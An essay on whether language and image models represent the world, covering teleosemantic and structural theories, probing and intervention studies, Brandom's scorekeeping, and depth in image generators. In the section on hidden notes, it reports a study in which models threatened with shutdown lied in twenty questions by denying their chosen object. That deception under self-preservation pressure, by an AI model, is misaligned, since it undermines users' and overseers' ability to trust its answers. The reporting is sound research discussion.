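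Teleosemanticists also disagree about simpler cases. Karen Neander held that the state that makes a toad snap represents something small, dark and moving, rather than a fly as such. Someone who prefers Neander's answer to Shea's will be inclined to say that a network's states represent patterns in text, because those are what the states respond to most directly. Part of the dispute about language models therefore comes from this older disagreement, which more facts about language models won't resolve.

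*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand a subject without having states directed at the world. If so, good answers about geography would not by themselves show that a model has states about places.

### When a structural match counts

Williams sets two conditions for exploitation. The network's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match something outside the network. The second condition is hard to check because the world and the text about it have similar structures. In several models trained only on text, terms for similar colors produce similar patterns of activity. The models may be exploiting a match with the way people use color words, and may match the colors themselves only because that usage does.

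What counts as success also depends on the task. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word. Williams therefore worries that a model that only takes in and produces text may not perform the right kind of task. If all its tasks are about text, only a match between its internal states and the structure of text could explain its success.

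Williams uses training history to decide what a model's task is. A base model's task is to produce probable text. A chatbot also produces only text, but its task can be to give true answers, because feedback can penalize false ones. He doesn't rule out that a base model's internal states are about real things too, because the model might use real-world structure to find a probable next word. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the actual capital and then choose a wrong one.

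He proposes an experiment to tell the possibilities apart. People often mention Australia together with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust a network's internal geometry to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, or to fit the pairs that writers most often mention together, and see which change improves performance more. Better performance would mean more probable words for a base model and more accurate answers for a model with feedback training.

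Yetman drops the requirement of success. A visitor to Toronto who always holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman instead requires robust behavior, which stays much the same when conditions change slightly. A system represents a feature if one of its states carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behavior. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink to the visitor, whose behavior is unrelated to it. Yetman uses this account to argue that models don't work entirely by memorization and table lookup, but stays neutral on whether their states represent text or the world.

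The upside-down map shows that a representation needn't lead to success every time. But a mapmaker decided which way up the Toronto map goes, and no one has done the same for a network's internal states, so something else has to determine the correct way to read them. Past success is a good candidate, which supports Williams's view of what fixes a state's content.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) go further and argue that language models have robust representations of the world. They collect five conditions from rival theories and find evidence for each: the models' internal states carry information, affect behavior, take part in recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They reject the octopus argument partly because a capable reader of text could form hypotheses about what produced it, as scientists do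 about things too small to see. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained networks on sequences generated by a simple process with hidden states. The networks' activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, in the geometric arrangement that theory had predicted.

Their case is weakest on selection. They are right that training preserves weights that reduce error, much as evolution preserves useful traits, and that the lack of random mutation matters little. But this shows only that selection takes place, not whether it favors states that track the world or states that track the text. They also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. Meeting these conditions therefore falls far short of having something at stake, which Smith required.

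### Board states, places and dates

Experiments have tested some of these claims. In the Othello-GPT study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the network's activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this accuracy was not enough to show that the network represented the board. The activity might have contained only the list of moves, and a powerful probe could have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from the moves, in which case the probe would have represented the board rather than the network.

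That explanation became much less likely when researchers edited the network's internal activity to flip squares on the board it represented, and the predicted moves changed to match. The network predicted suitable moves even for boards that no legal game could reach. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler encoding, in which each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

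Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of space and time in Meta's language model Llama-2. Their data included 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They gave the model each name, recorded its internal activity, and trained a probe to predict the place's coordinates or the person's year of death from that activity. They scored the predictions on names the probe had not seen, using *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores about 0, and perfect predictions score 1. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models have "coherent and grounded representations" of the world and not just a large collection of superficial statistics.

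Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis without a language model. He used *static* vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarize which words a word tends to appear with. The program that supplies them does no reasoning about a place and only looks its vector up. He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. The results for 5,984 places that the probes had not seen were:

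| What the probe reads | *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the static vectors for the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vector for the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average coordinates of a place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's ordering of places from south to north correlated only weakly with the real one (*r* = 0.35). Barenholtz also found that the names of eastern places have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the names of western places have vectors close to those of American universities. A probe can use such clues to estimate longitude,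 even though none of them is a coordinate.

Barenholtz's results undermine the inference from a successful probe to an internal map, but they don't show that language models lack one, and he doesn't claim that they do. Pythia matches the Wikipedia vectors on *R*² but has less than half their median error, so the network seems to add something. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and its weak ordering within countries may not hold for current models. The results also count against the idea that word statistics contain nothing about the world, since patterns in how people write contain approximate geographic information. It is still unclear whether the network uses that information as a map.

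### Whether models use what probes find

Williams describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who found the directions in two older language models' activity that encoded latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activity away from the correct coordinates of the city in the prompt, the models got much worse at completing sentences of the form "*city* is located in the country of". The completions therefore depended on something along those directions. But Williams notes that both models were base models, so by his standard the researchers should have scored the continuations for probability rather than truth. They also didn't test whether disturbing a structure that matched word statistics instead of geography would hurt performance as much.

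In another study that Williams discusses, Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a model adds to its activity when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was about to output "China", it tended to output "Beijing". This is good evidence that the model uses a consistent relation between countries and capitals. However, the method had no effect in 37% of cases.

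A model can also construct a representation from its prompt without using it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model has constructed a representation and interventions to test whether the model uses it. According to the title, a few worked examples in the prompt can lead the model to use the representation. If a probe succeeds but an intervention fails, the probe may therefore have found a representation that the model can use under other conditions.

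Testing a model on new tasks can provide some evidence that it uses its internal representations, without altering the network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3, a text-only model, a few color names along with the amounts of red, green and blue light that produce those colors. After seeing examples of reds only, GPT-3 could estimate the numbers for blues. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole color space in case GPT-3 had memorized published color tables. This gave every color unfamiliar numbers but preserved the relations between colors. The test can't show whether GPT-3 learned those relations from how colors look to people or from how people write about them, though for a text-only model there may be no difference.

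### A street map behind bad directions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, describes a network that performed well but didn't appear to have the map it needed. The researchers trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and previous turns. The best network, which learned from random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its choices included many streets that don't exist, and its routes got much worse when they repeatedly forced the taxi off course.

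Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network that correctly tracks the current location should accept the same continuations after both. The network passed every time for continuations of a single turn, but only about half the time for longer ones. The researchers concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true street map.

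Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the network. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in the activity that stood for that intersection. From these directions they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested.

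They then tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted its direction from the activity and added the direction for the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then output the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when they used random intersections. The network also encoded some information about streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then gave the network a move, the direction that grew most was usually that of the intersection where the move would lead.

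The bad routes had another cause. The network represents thousands of intersections as directions within a small part of its activity, so those directions overlap. Most training rides began about nine moves from the destination, but the test rides typically began 32 moves away. On long rides the signal for the taxi's position faded, and the signal for a wrong intersection sometimes became the strongest. The network then produced a turn that would have been legal at a different intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout the ride, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With forced detours, the share that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Some rides still failed, so the fading signal may not be the only problem.

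This is a reason not to conclude from a system's mistakes that it has no representation. Barenholtz's work gives a reason not to conclude from a successful probe that it has one, and Beckmann and colleagues are careful about this too. A probe can recover the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections from the network's activity almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.988), but they say they haven't shown that the network uses that layout rather than its record of which moves lead where.

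The results depended heavily on the training data. A network trained only on shortest routes represented the direction of its destination, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of its intersections. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games passed their tests, but one trained on championship games failed as soon as they replaced its moves with other legal ones. Human writing may be closer to championship play than to a random walk, because people write about what interests them and leave out what they take for granted. This is a reason to expect ordinary language models to have patchier maps than these experimental ones.

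*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, tests whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted them very well. Then they trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. A network that had discovered Newton's mechanics should have needed little help, but this one's predictions fit a nonsensical law of force. It hadn't learned Newtonian gravity in a form it could reuse, but it may still have represented the planets' positions and paths. Johannes Kepler's work was about planets even though he described the shape of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained it.

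### One feature under three theories

Suppose a language model has a city-location feature, a direction in its activity along which values rise with the latitude of the city the text is about. Interventions have shown that the model uses this feature to compare how far north two cities are. Suppose also that an old reference book wrongly placed a small Polish town near the Baltic coast instead of the Czech border, and that almost everything written about the town repeats the mistake. For this town, the feature takes a value that fits the coast. The theories disagree about whether the feature is wrong.

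An informational theory doesn't clearly settle what the feature is about. Across thousands of cities, the feature carries information about their real latitudes, but it carries slightly more about the latitudes writers give them, because it matches the writers even where they are wrong. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, the feature is about what people write, and its value for the town is correct. Someone who thinks it is about the town's location needs a reason to prefer the weaker correlation.

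On a structural theory, the order of the feature's values mirrors the order of the cities from south to north, and the model exploits the match. To find out whether the model exploits a match with the real locations or with what has been written about them, researchers could change the value for this one town to fit its real location. A base model would then predict text about the town less well, so the match with the writing explains that model's success, at least in this case. For a model whose task is to give true answers, the same change would be an improvement, and the original value would be a mistake about Poland. The answer therefore depends on the model's task, which Williams determines from how the model was trained.

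According to teleosemantics, a model's training history determines what its features represent. If the feature survived feedback training because it helped the model give accurate answers about where cities are, Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that its function is to track latitude and that it misrepresents this town. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* implies that the feature correctly represents what people believe about the town. In a base model, the feature would be a summary of word statistics on that paper's account, and would again be correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière would allow that even a base model's feature might have the function of tracking latitude, if tracking it was the most efficient way to predict what people write about cities.

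The three theories can imply the same correct value for every city that people have located correctly, so ordinary accuracy tests can't show which theory is right. A change in training could narrow the disagreement. If developers rewarded the model for matching satellite coordinates, the value for this town would lower the model's score, no matter how many books and raters gave the same location. That would make it much harder to argue that the feature's function was to track what people believe.

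## The view that commitments are attributed by other speakers

Smith looked for commitment in a system's own stake in the world, whereas Robert Brandom found it in the relations between speakers. On Brandom's account, a commitment is rather like a debt. A borrower owes the money even when not thinking about it, and the amount owed depends on what the two parties have signed and paid. If Brandom is right, we can ask what a chatbot is committed to without first finding out what its internal states represent.

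### Keeping score

Brandom set out the account in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and called the practice behind it *scorekeeping*. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) summarizes it as people in a conversation keeping track of what each of them is committed and entitled to, and updating the record as they talk. Commitment here means assertoric commitment, the duty to defend a claim or withdraw it. Entitlement is the right to make a claim, usually because one can give reasons for it. Someone who asserts that a bridge is open but is only guessing has the commitment without the entitlement.

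Speakers are also committed to much that they never say. People accept the step from "I have twenty dollars" to "I can buy that twenty-dollar paperback", although formal logic requires extra premises, such as that a shop nearby sells it. Brandom calls steps like this *material inferences*. Some claims exclude each other, so nobody can be entitled to say both that an apple is green and that it is red.

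Suppose a resident asks a city's chatbot how to cross the river on foot, and it answers that there is a footbridge at the end of Mill Lane. The resident asks how it knows. It cites the city's bridge register, last revised in March. The resident then pastes in a news story from this week about a flood that carried the bridge away, and the chatbot writes that it was wrong and the bridge has gone. Finally the resident asks for the shortest walk to the mill on the far bank, and the chatbot gives a route that crosses the river at the end of Mill Lane. A careful scorekeeper would have this record:

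| After the answer about | The chatbot is committed to | The resident may ask it to justify |
|---|---|---|
| the crossing | There is a footbridge at the end of Mill Lane, and people can walk across the river there | How it knows |
| the register | The same, and the March register lists the bridge | Why a register from March is good enough today |
| the flood | The bridge has gone, though the March register lists it | Why it trusts the news story over the register |
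| the walk to the mill | The bridge has gone, and people can walk across the river there | How both can be true, unless it withdraws one |

This record doesn't describe the network. The clash at the end counts against the chatbot even if no internal state registered it, because the resident can infer it from the route. Rousse complained that a chatbot that gives way to every objection hasn't really withdrawn anything. A scorekeeper would count the withdrawal, but would also stop treating the chatbot as entitled to much, because it drops its claims whenever somebody disagrees.

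Different people can attribute different commitments to the same speaker, and all of them can be mistaken. Brandom distinguishes between a speaker being treated as committed and actually being committed, partly to answer critics who say that his theory makes correctness a matter of opinion.

### Whether the score needs a world

Arai and Tsugawa argue that text-only language models fit Brandom's theory well because neither needs content directed at the world. Brandom explains talk of reference through links between expressions. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", the word "it" takes its meaning from "that pig". Arai and Tsugawa show that the early language model BERT links "it" strongly to both "that" and "pig". They also point out that models learn to go from "apple" to "fruit" through patterns of use, without a stored premise that all apples are fruits. A model can do both without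 encountering a pig or an apple.

They then imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably come to "believe" the new sentence, so nothing guarantees that the model represents the world. They conclude that for a chatbot, truth is a matter of consensus between it and the people who use and rate it. A low rating works as a *sanction*, the penalty that makes some moves in a practice incorrect.

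The apple example shows that people can mislead a model. They could also mislead a child who had only read about apples, and the child's false belief would still be about apples. Arai and Tsugawa do show that one can describe a model's part in a conversation without deciding whether its states represent the world. This doesn't conflict with the experiments on Othello or Manhattan, which concern a different question.

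They concede several limits. Brandom thinks that using concepts takes a rational being, and they leave open whether models qualify. His theory is about whole propositions, while a network computes with continuous vectors. It treats assertion as the basic speech act, but it's unclear whether anything in a model distinguishes assertions from other speech acts. Brandom also holds that the world has a conceptual structure of its own, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that we can learn nothing from models about how the world is structured.

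A point they make in a footnote seems more damaging than any of these. They say that a text-only model may fit only "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves perception out of inference, whereas Brandom's own theory can include it. They consider this harmless because models that take images could fit his version. But perception lets one person overrule everyone else. Consensus can't be the final authority in a practice that allows this, because a walker who sees a gap where the bridge used to be is entitled to say so even if the register still lists the bridge and the whole town says it is there.

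### An object that nobody has chosen

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a case in which a chatbot makes a claim about a particular thing when there is no such thing. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They say that a chatbot that agrees to think of an object makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, rather than picking an object and sticking to it. Many objects may fit at any point, and each new answer rules some out. They describe the remaining objects as existing in "superposition".

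Their evidence comes from the end of the game. When the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. This couldn't happen if it had settled on one object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a "surprise" version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

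This happens because a plain chat system carries only the transcript from one turn to the next. Two games with the same transcript put the model in the same state, so they can't contain different secrets. Shkolnikov (2026) tested this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* on two recent open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Shkolnikov gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked for the choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the hidden part of the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave about 99.9% of their probability to 8, so they can keep to a choice once there is one.

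On Brandom's account, a chatbot that says it has thought of an object is committed to there being one particular object, and that claim is false from the start. Its later answers commit it to there being something that is, say, alive and smaller than a cat, which is true of many things. It can therefore honor every commitment about *some* object without being committed to any particular one. Smith's copy command does better, because "whatever is in the drive" at least picks out one USB stick at any given moment.

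The result doesn't extend to footbridges, though. The secret object in the game depends entirely on the player's choice, so if the player hasn't chosen one, there is nothing to be right or wrong about. The Mill Lane footbridge exists or doesn't, regardless of what a chatbot has settled on, and its name stays in the transcript for everyone to see.

Shanahan and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot's answers would be consistent with one another. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports five games, played on November 26, 2026, in which ChatGPT Voice's answers were not. It had to pick a five-digit number and score the researchers' guesses. It said each time that it had picked one, but it contradicted itself in every game, and the first contradiction always came between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the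 only possible number, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it told them that only two digits were right. At the end of four games it named a number that conflicted with at least four of its own answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten the number. Five games on one account are a small sample, but the transcripts are public, so anyone can check the contradictions.

### Reasoning and hidden notes

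In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues remarked that a chatbot could easily solve the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue. Later tests mostly support this. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models host Hangman. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that fit the clues. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and no other. When the models could see only the public conversation, they passed in 2% to 12% of games. When they could also see their own earlier reasoning, they passed in 82% to 98%. With a short private note, rewritten every turn, they passed in 76% to 100%.

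Reasoning before answering therefore isn't enough if the system then discards the reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues saw this in Google's Gemini 3, whose app shows a summary of the model's reasoning. The model chose "GALAXY" in its first turn, but when asked whether the word contained an A, it said no, and its reasoning was now about "JUNGLE". Six blanks fit either word, but the correct answer about the A differs. A system that receives only the blanks and the question will respond the same way whichever word it chose, so it can't be reliably right about both. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it, while OpenAI hasn't documented what its voice product does with earlier reasoning.

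Notes didn't work equally well everywhere. When the models played a patient with a hidden illness, one passed only 18% of the time even with a private note. A model can also fail to keep to a choice it has written down. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had three models write their chosen object in a separate field on every turn of twenty questions. They then copied the game and asked about a different candidate in each copy. In the ordinary game, no model denied every candidate. When the models were told they would be shut down if they lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. The score counts only the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't distinguish between two ways of abandoning a choice, denying the recorded object and quietly writing down a new one.

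A model can also settle on an answer before its reply shows it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, simple arithmetic questions and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each point they compared the probabilities of the possible verdicts. The preference for the eventual answer became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, including in some cases where that answer was wrong. "Commit" here means a stable preference, and no other speaker can hold the model to that preference until the model writes its answer.

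The games raise a difficulty for the view that only the public record matters. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no secret number but always gives an answer consistent with its earlier ones. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. Such a host would also pass the consistency test in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark in which a model loses as soon as its answers contradict one another. A scorekeeper would have the same record for both hosts, but only the honest host told the truth when it said it had picked a number. Brandom can accept this, because his theory is about what a speaker is answerable for, and the facts determine whether the claim is true. But then whether a host has kept its word can depend on something hidden from the other players.

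### What ChatGPT's answers implied about what exists

An early study of ontological commitment found contradictions of a different kind. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) used a test close to Quine's, asking what has to exist for ChatGPT's answers to be true. They studied version 3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced. They attributed the commitments to the text rather than the model, reasoning that a parrot trained to say "There are possible worlds!" doesn't thereby hold a view in metaphysics.

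Asking ChatGPT directly for its basic categories produced textbook philosophy, so the study used indirect questions, such as what distinguishes a monkey from a hammer. The answers regularly separated concrete things from abstract ones, living things from lifeless ones, and a person from that person's life. Beyond this stable core, they were less orderly. ChatGPT classified a coin as both concrete and abstract, and a shadow as a concrete entity in one conversation but not in another. It wrote that national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, and later in the same session that a flag is physical and not abstract. It agreed that the late Kirk Douglas is Michael Douglas's father, then gave conflicting answers about whether it follows that Kirk Douglas exists.

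Some of this is ordinary ambiguity. Many people would hesitate over whether a shadow is a thing. Köhler and Neuhaus suggest that "entity" may have had different senses in the two conversations, although they ultimately attribute the difference to chance. The answers about the flag are harder to excuse as ambiguity, and a scorekeeper could have asked ChatGPT to withdraw one of them.

The two answers about shadows also raise the question of whose score is being kept. A clerk who tells one walker that the bridge is standing and another that it has gone has to answer to both walkers. A chatbot without memory, however, starts each conversation with an empty record. Its two answers count as self-contradiction if the speaker is the model or the company that runs it, but not if the speaker is the individual conversation.

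### Who has to answer

Suppose the resident follows the chatbot's route and finds no bridge. On Arai and Tsugawa's account, the model itself might receive the sanction, as negative feedback in training. But that sanction would fall on whatever version developers train next, and the resident may have no part in imposing it. It is also unclear whether changing a model's weights harms the model, unless it has the kind of stake that Smith said it lacks.

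Shanahan and colleagues would add that the chatbot was playing a part. They hold that it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, so it can't lie or make an honest mistake, although it can play a character who does. An actor who says on stage that a bridge is safe owes the audience nothing. But the city offered its chatbot to people who use its answers to plan walks, and they are entitled to complain about a wrong answer however it was produced. Role play may explain how the answer arose without settling who is responsible for it.

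In practice, people and organizations bear the penalty. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer named Lee, whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that a chatbot had invented. Lawyers are supposed to retrieve and read an opinion before they cite it. Lee was open to sanction because she hadn't done this and because her profession could disbar her, whereas the model had no license to lose.

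This suggests an objection to treating chatbots as committed speakers at all. A chatbot's sentence can name a real court or bridge, and people can check it and find it false, but nothing in the system that produced it is accountable for the mistake. On this objection, the output is like a misprinted guidebook, for which only the publisher is responsible.

Anotherpanacea replies that answerability can come from a wider arrangement of tools, corrections and accountable users, "practices that let the world push back". If a model searches a database of cases before citing one, the search can show that *Matter of Bourguignon* isn't there. Shanahan (2024) similarly argues in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can walk over to a pot, look inside, and change what they say about whether it is full. A plain chatbot can't do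 that, but the word becomes more apt as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies.

The arrangement would divide work that a human speaker usually does alone. The chatbot could give reasons, check them and withdraw a claim, while the city corrects the register and compensates anyone it has misled. A critic can still say that only the city is committed. Only the city seems to bear the penalty, but a chatbot with access to the register can reply to a challenge, unlike a guidebook.

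Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a small arrangement of this kind for their guessing game. A server outside the model draws the number and combines it with a random string to compute a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The player receives the code before the first guess. Ordinary software scores each guess, and the model only reads out the result. At the end the server reveals the number and the string, and the player can recompute the code to verify that somebody settled on a particular number and kept to it, even though the model had no access to the number until then.

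## Whether image generators represent pictures or scenes

Brandom's account of commitment is little help with image generators, because they don't defend or withdraw claims. But a picture is easier to check than a sentence in one respect, because its parts have to be consistent with each other. A picture of a footbridge, for example, shows the bridge from some position and under some light, with some things in front of it and others behind. Researchers have looked for inconsistencies in generated pictures, and for information about depth and foreground objects in the activity of the networks that make them.

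### Learning to remove noise

Suppose a training collection contains a photograph with the caption "a wooden footbridge over a river". In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, one network first compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, *z*. The training program then picks a noise level *t*, draws a grid of random numbers *ε*, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

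The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at low noise levels, where the photograph is nearly intact, and close to 0 at high ones, where almost nothing of it remains. A second network receives the mixture, the noise level and an encoding of the caption, *y*. It outputs an estimate of the noise, written $\epsilon_\theta$, where *θ* stands for its weights. The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the estimate, averaged over many pictures, noise levels and random draws:

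$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and uses these estimates to remove it step by step. Another network then turns the finished grid into pixels. Many newer systems use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network learns which direction leads from the noise toward a picture.

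To remove a little noise, the network mostly needs information about texture, such as the grain of planks and the way edges continue. When the image is nearly all noise, the network has only the caption and a few faint shapes to work from, so information about how bridges usually sit over rivers would improve its estimate. The loss formula contains no term for bridges, distance or sunlight, but as with next-token prediction, that doesn't show what the network uses to lower its loss.

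### What a generator could get right

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that "a painting of a horse" is an ambiguous request. It could mean an image in the style of a painting or an image of a room with a framed painting on the wall. They define a scene as a small fragment of a real or imagined world, which a text can describe and an image can depict. They also note that a picture of a cat can stand for cats in general or for one particular cat.

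An image generator could be committed to a picture, to a kind of scene, or to a particular object. Here, being committed to something means working to get it right, which doesn't require having a stake in the result. Suppose a user asks for the footbridge at the end of Mill Lane at sunset. A generator committed only to the picture would produce colors and shapes that tend to appear together in images with such captions. One committed to a kind of scene would show a bridge in three-dimensional space, with the sun in one place and every shadow pointing away from it. One committed to the particular bridge would have to show the one at Mill Lane, including details such as its railings and missing plank. A flawless picture of an invented bridge would satisfy the commitment to a kind of scene but not the commitment to that particular bridge.

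### Depth inside the network

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for representations of depth in the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on flat pictures without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 images and kept 617, leaving out corrupted or offensive ones and those, such as black-and-white comics, in which depth makes little sense. One existing vision program estimated how far away each part of an image looked, and another marked the main foreground object. Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on 246 of the images to predict these labels from the network's internal activity, and tested the probes on the other 371.

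By the last of 15 denoising steps, the foreground probes scored an average of 0.85 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The best probe of a network with random weights reached 0.30. The depth probes had an average error of 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the random network. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the unfinished image still looks mostly like static. In a picture of a hotel room, the network's activity revealed the layout by step 5, while the depth program failed on the unfinished image until step 11. This comparison slightly favors the network, because it had trained on noisy images and the depth program had not.

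To test whether the network used this information, Chen and colleagues moved the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. They then changed the network's activity during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the new outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the finished image usually moved too. Its median overlap with the new outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original image. Shifting the depth map in the same way reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

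Stable Diffusion has an available representation of depth, but it is less clear whether this is the depth of a scene or of a picture. There is no real hotel room to measure, so the labels came from a program that estimates depth from finished images, and the probes predicted those estimates. A skeptic could say that the network tracks pictorial cues, such as size and blur, that go together in photographs. One experiment counts somewhat against this. Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the depth representation and moved it farther away, editing only the depth map. In some images the object came out blurred, as a distant object would in a photograph with the foreground in focus. If changing one quantity makes several cues change together as they would with distance, it is reasonable to call that quantity distance. However, they did this by hand on a few images, so the result is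 suggestive at best.

*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that also found information in generative models about which way surfaces face, what color they are apart from the lighting, and which objects rest on which. *Iris-Z* (2026) describes an image generator that learned, through additional training, to output a depth map as well as an image. At the resolutions it trained on, it beat MoGe-3, a model built specifically for estimating geometry. This shows that a generator is a very good starting point for learning depth, but not that the original generator was using depth, since the additional training taught it about depth. Its depth maps also give relative distances rather than meters, so a kitchen and an accurate dollhouse version of it could have the same map.

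### Shadows and perspective

A network could represent depth and still draw impossible shadows. Sarkar and colleagues tested several image generators from 2023 for geometric errors like this. They first trained a classifier to tell generated images from real ones by their pixels, and kept only the images it was unsure about or got wrong. This removed most of the images that could be identified by odd textures. They then trained three more classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the straight lines in an image, another a map of how each point lies relative to the horizon and the vanishing points (where parallel lines appear to meet), and the third the outlines of objects and their shadows.

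Each classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. On indoor images where the pixel classifier did no better than guessing, the line classifier scored 0.82. On the equivalent outdoor images, the perspective classifier scored 0.84. One generated room contained two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources.

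A classifier can tell two sets of images apart without either set containing errors, for example if generated rooms have fewer lines. Sarkar and colleagues checked simple statistics of this kind and found that they distinguished the images better than chance but worse than the trained classifiers did. The parts of the images that influenced the classifiers most also included visibly wrong shadows and window grilles. Many of the errors were therefore probably real. Sarkar and colleagues suspected that more training data wouldn't remove them, because a correct shadow requires distant parts of an image to be tightly coordinated.

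Some of these problems have lasted. *ControlVP* (2025) describes parallel lines that fail to converge properly as a prominent fault of models such as Stable Diffusion. *Shedding Light*, by Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), measured lighting errors more exactly, using photographs of real rooms in which a matte gray ball had recorded where the light came from. The researchers covered the ball, asked 16 models from the past four years to paint a new one in its place, and worked out the direction of the light from the new ball's shading. The median error ranged from 11.4 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill to 34.8 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Leaving out the three worst models, the typical error was about 12 degrees when the light came from the front and 42 degrees when it came from above and behind.

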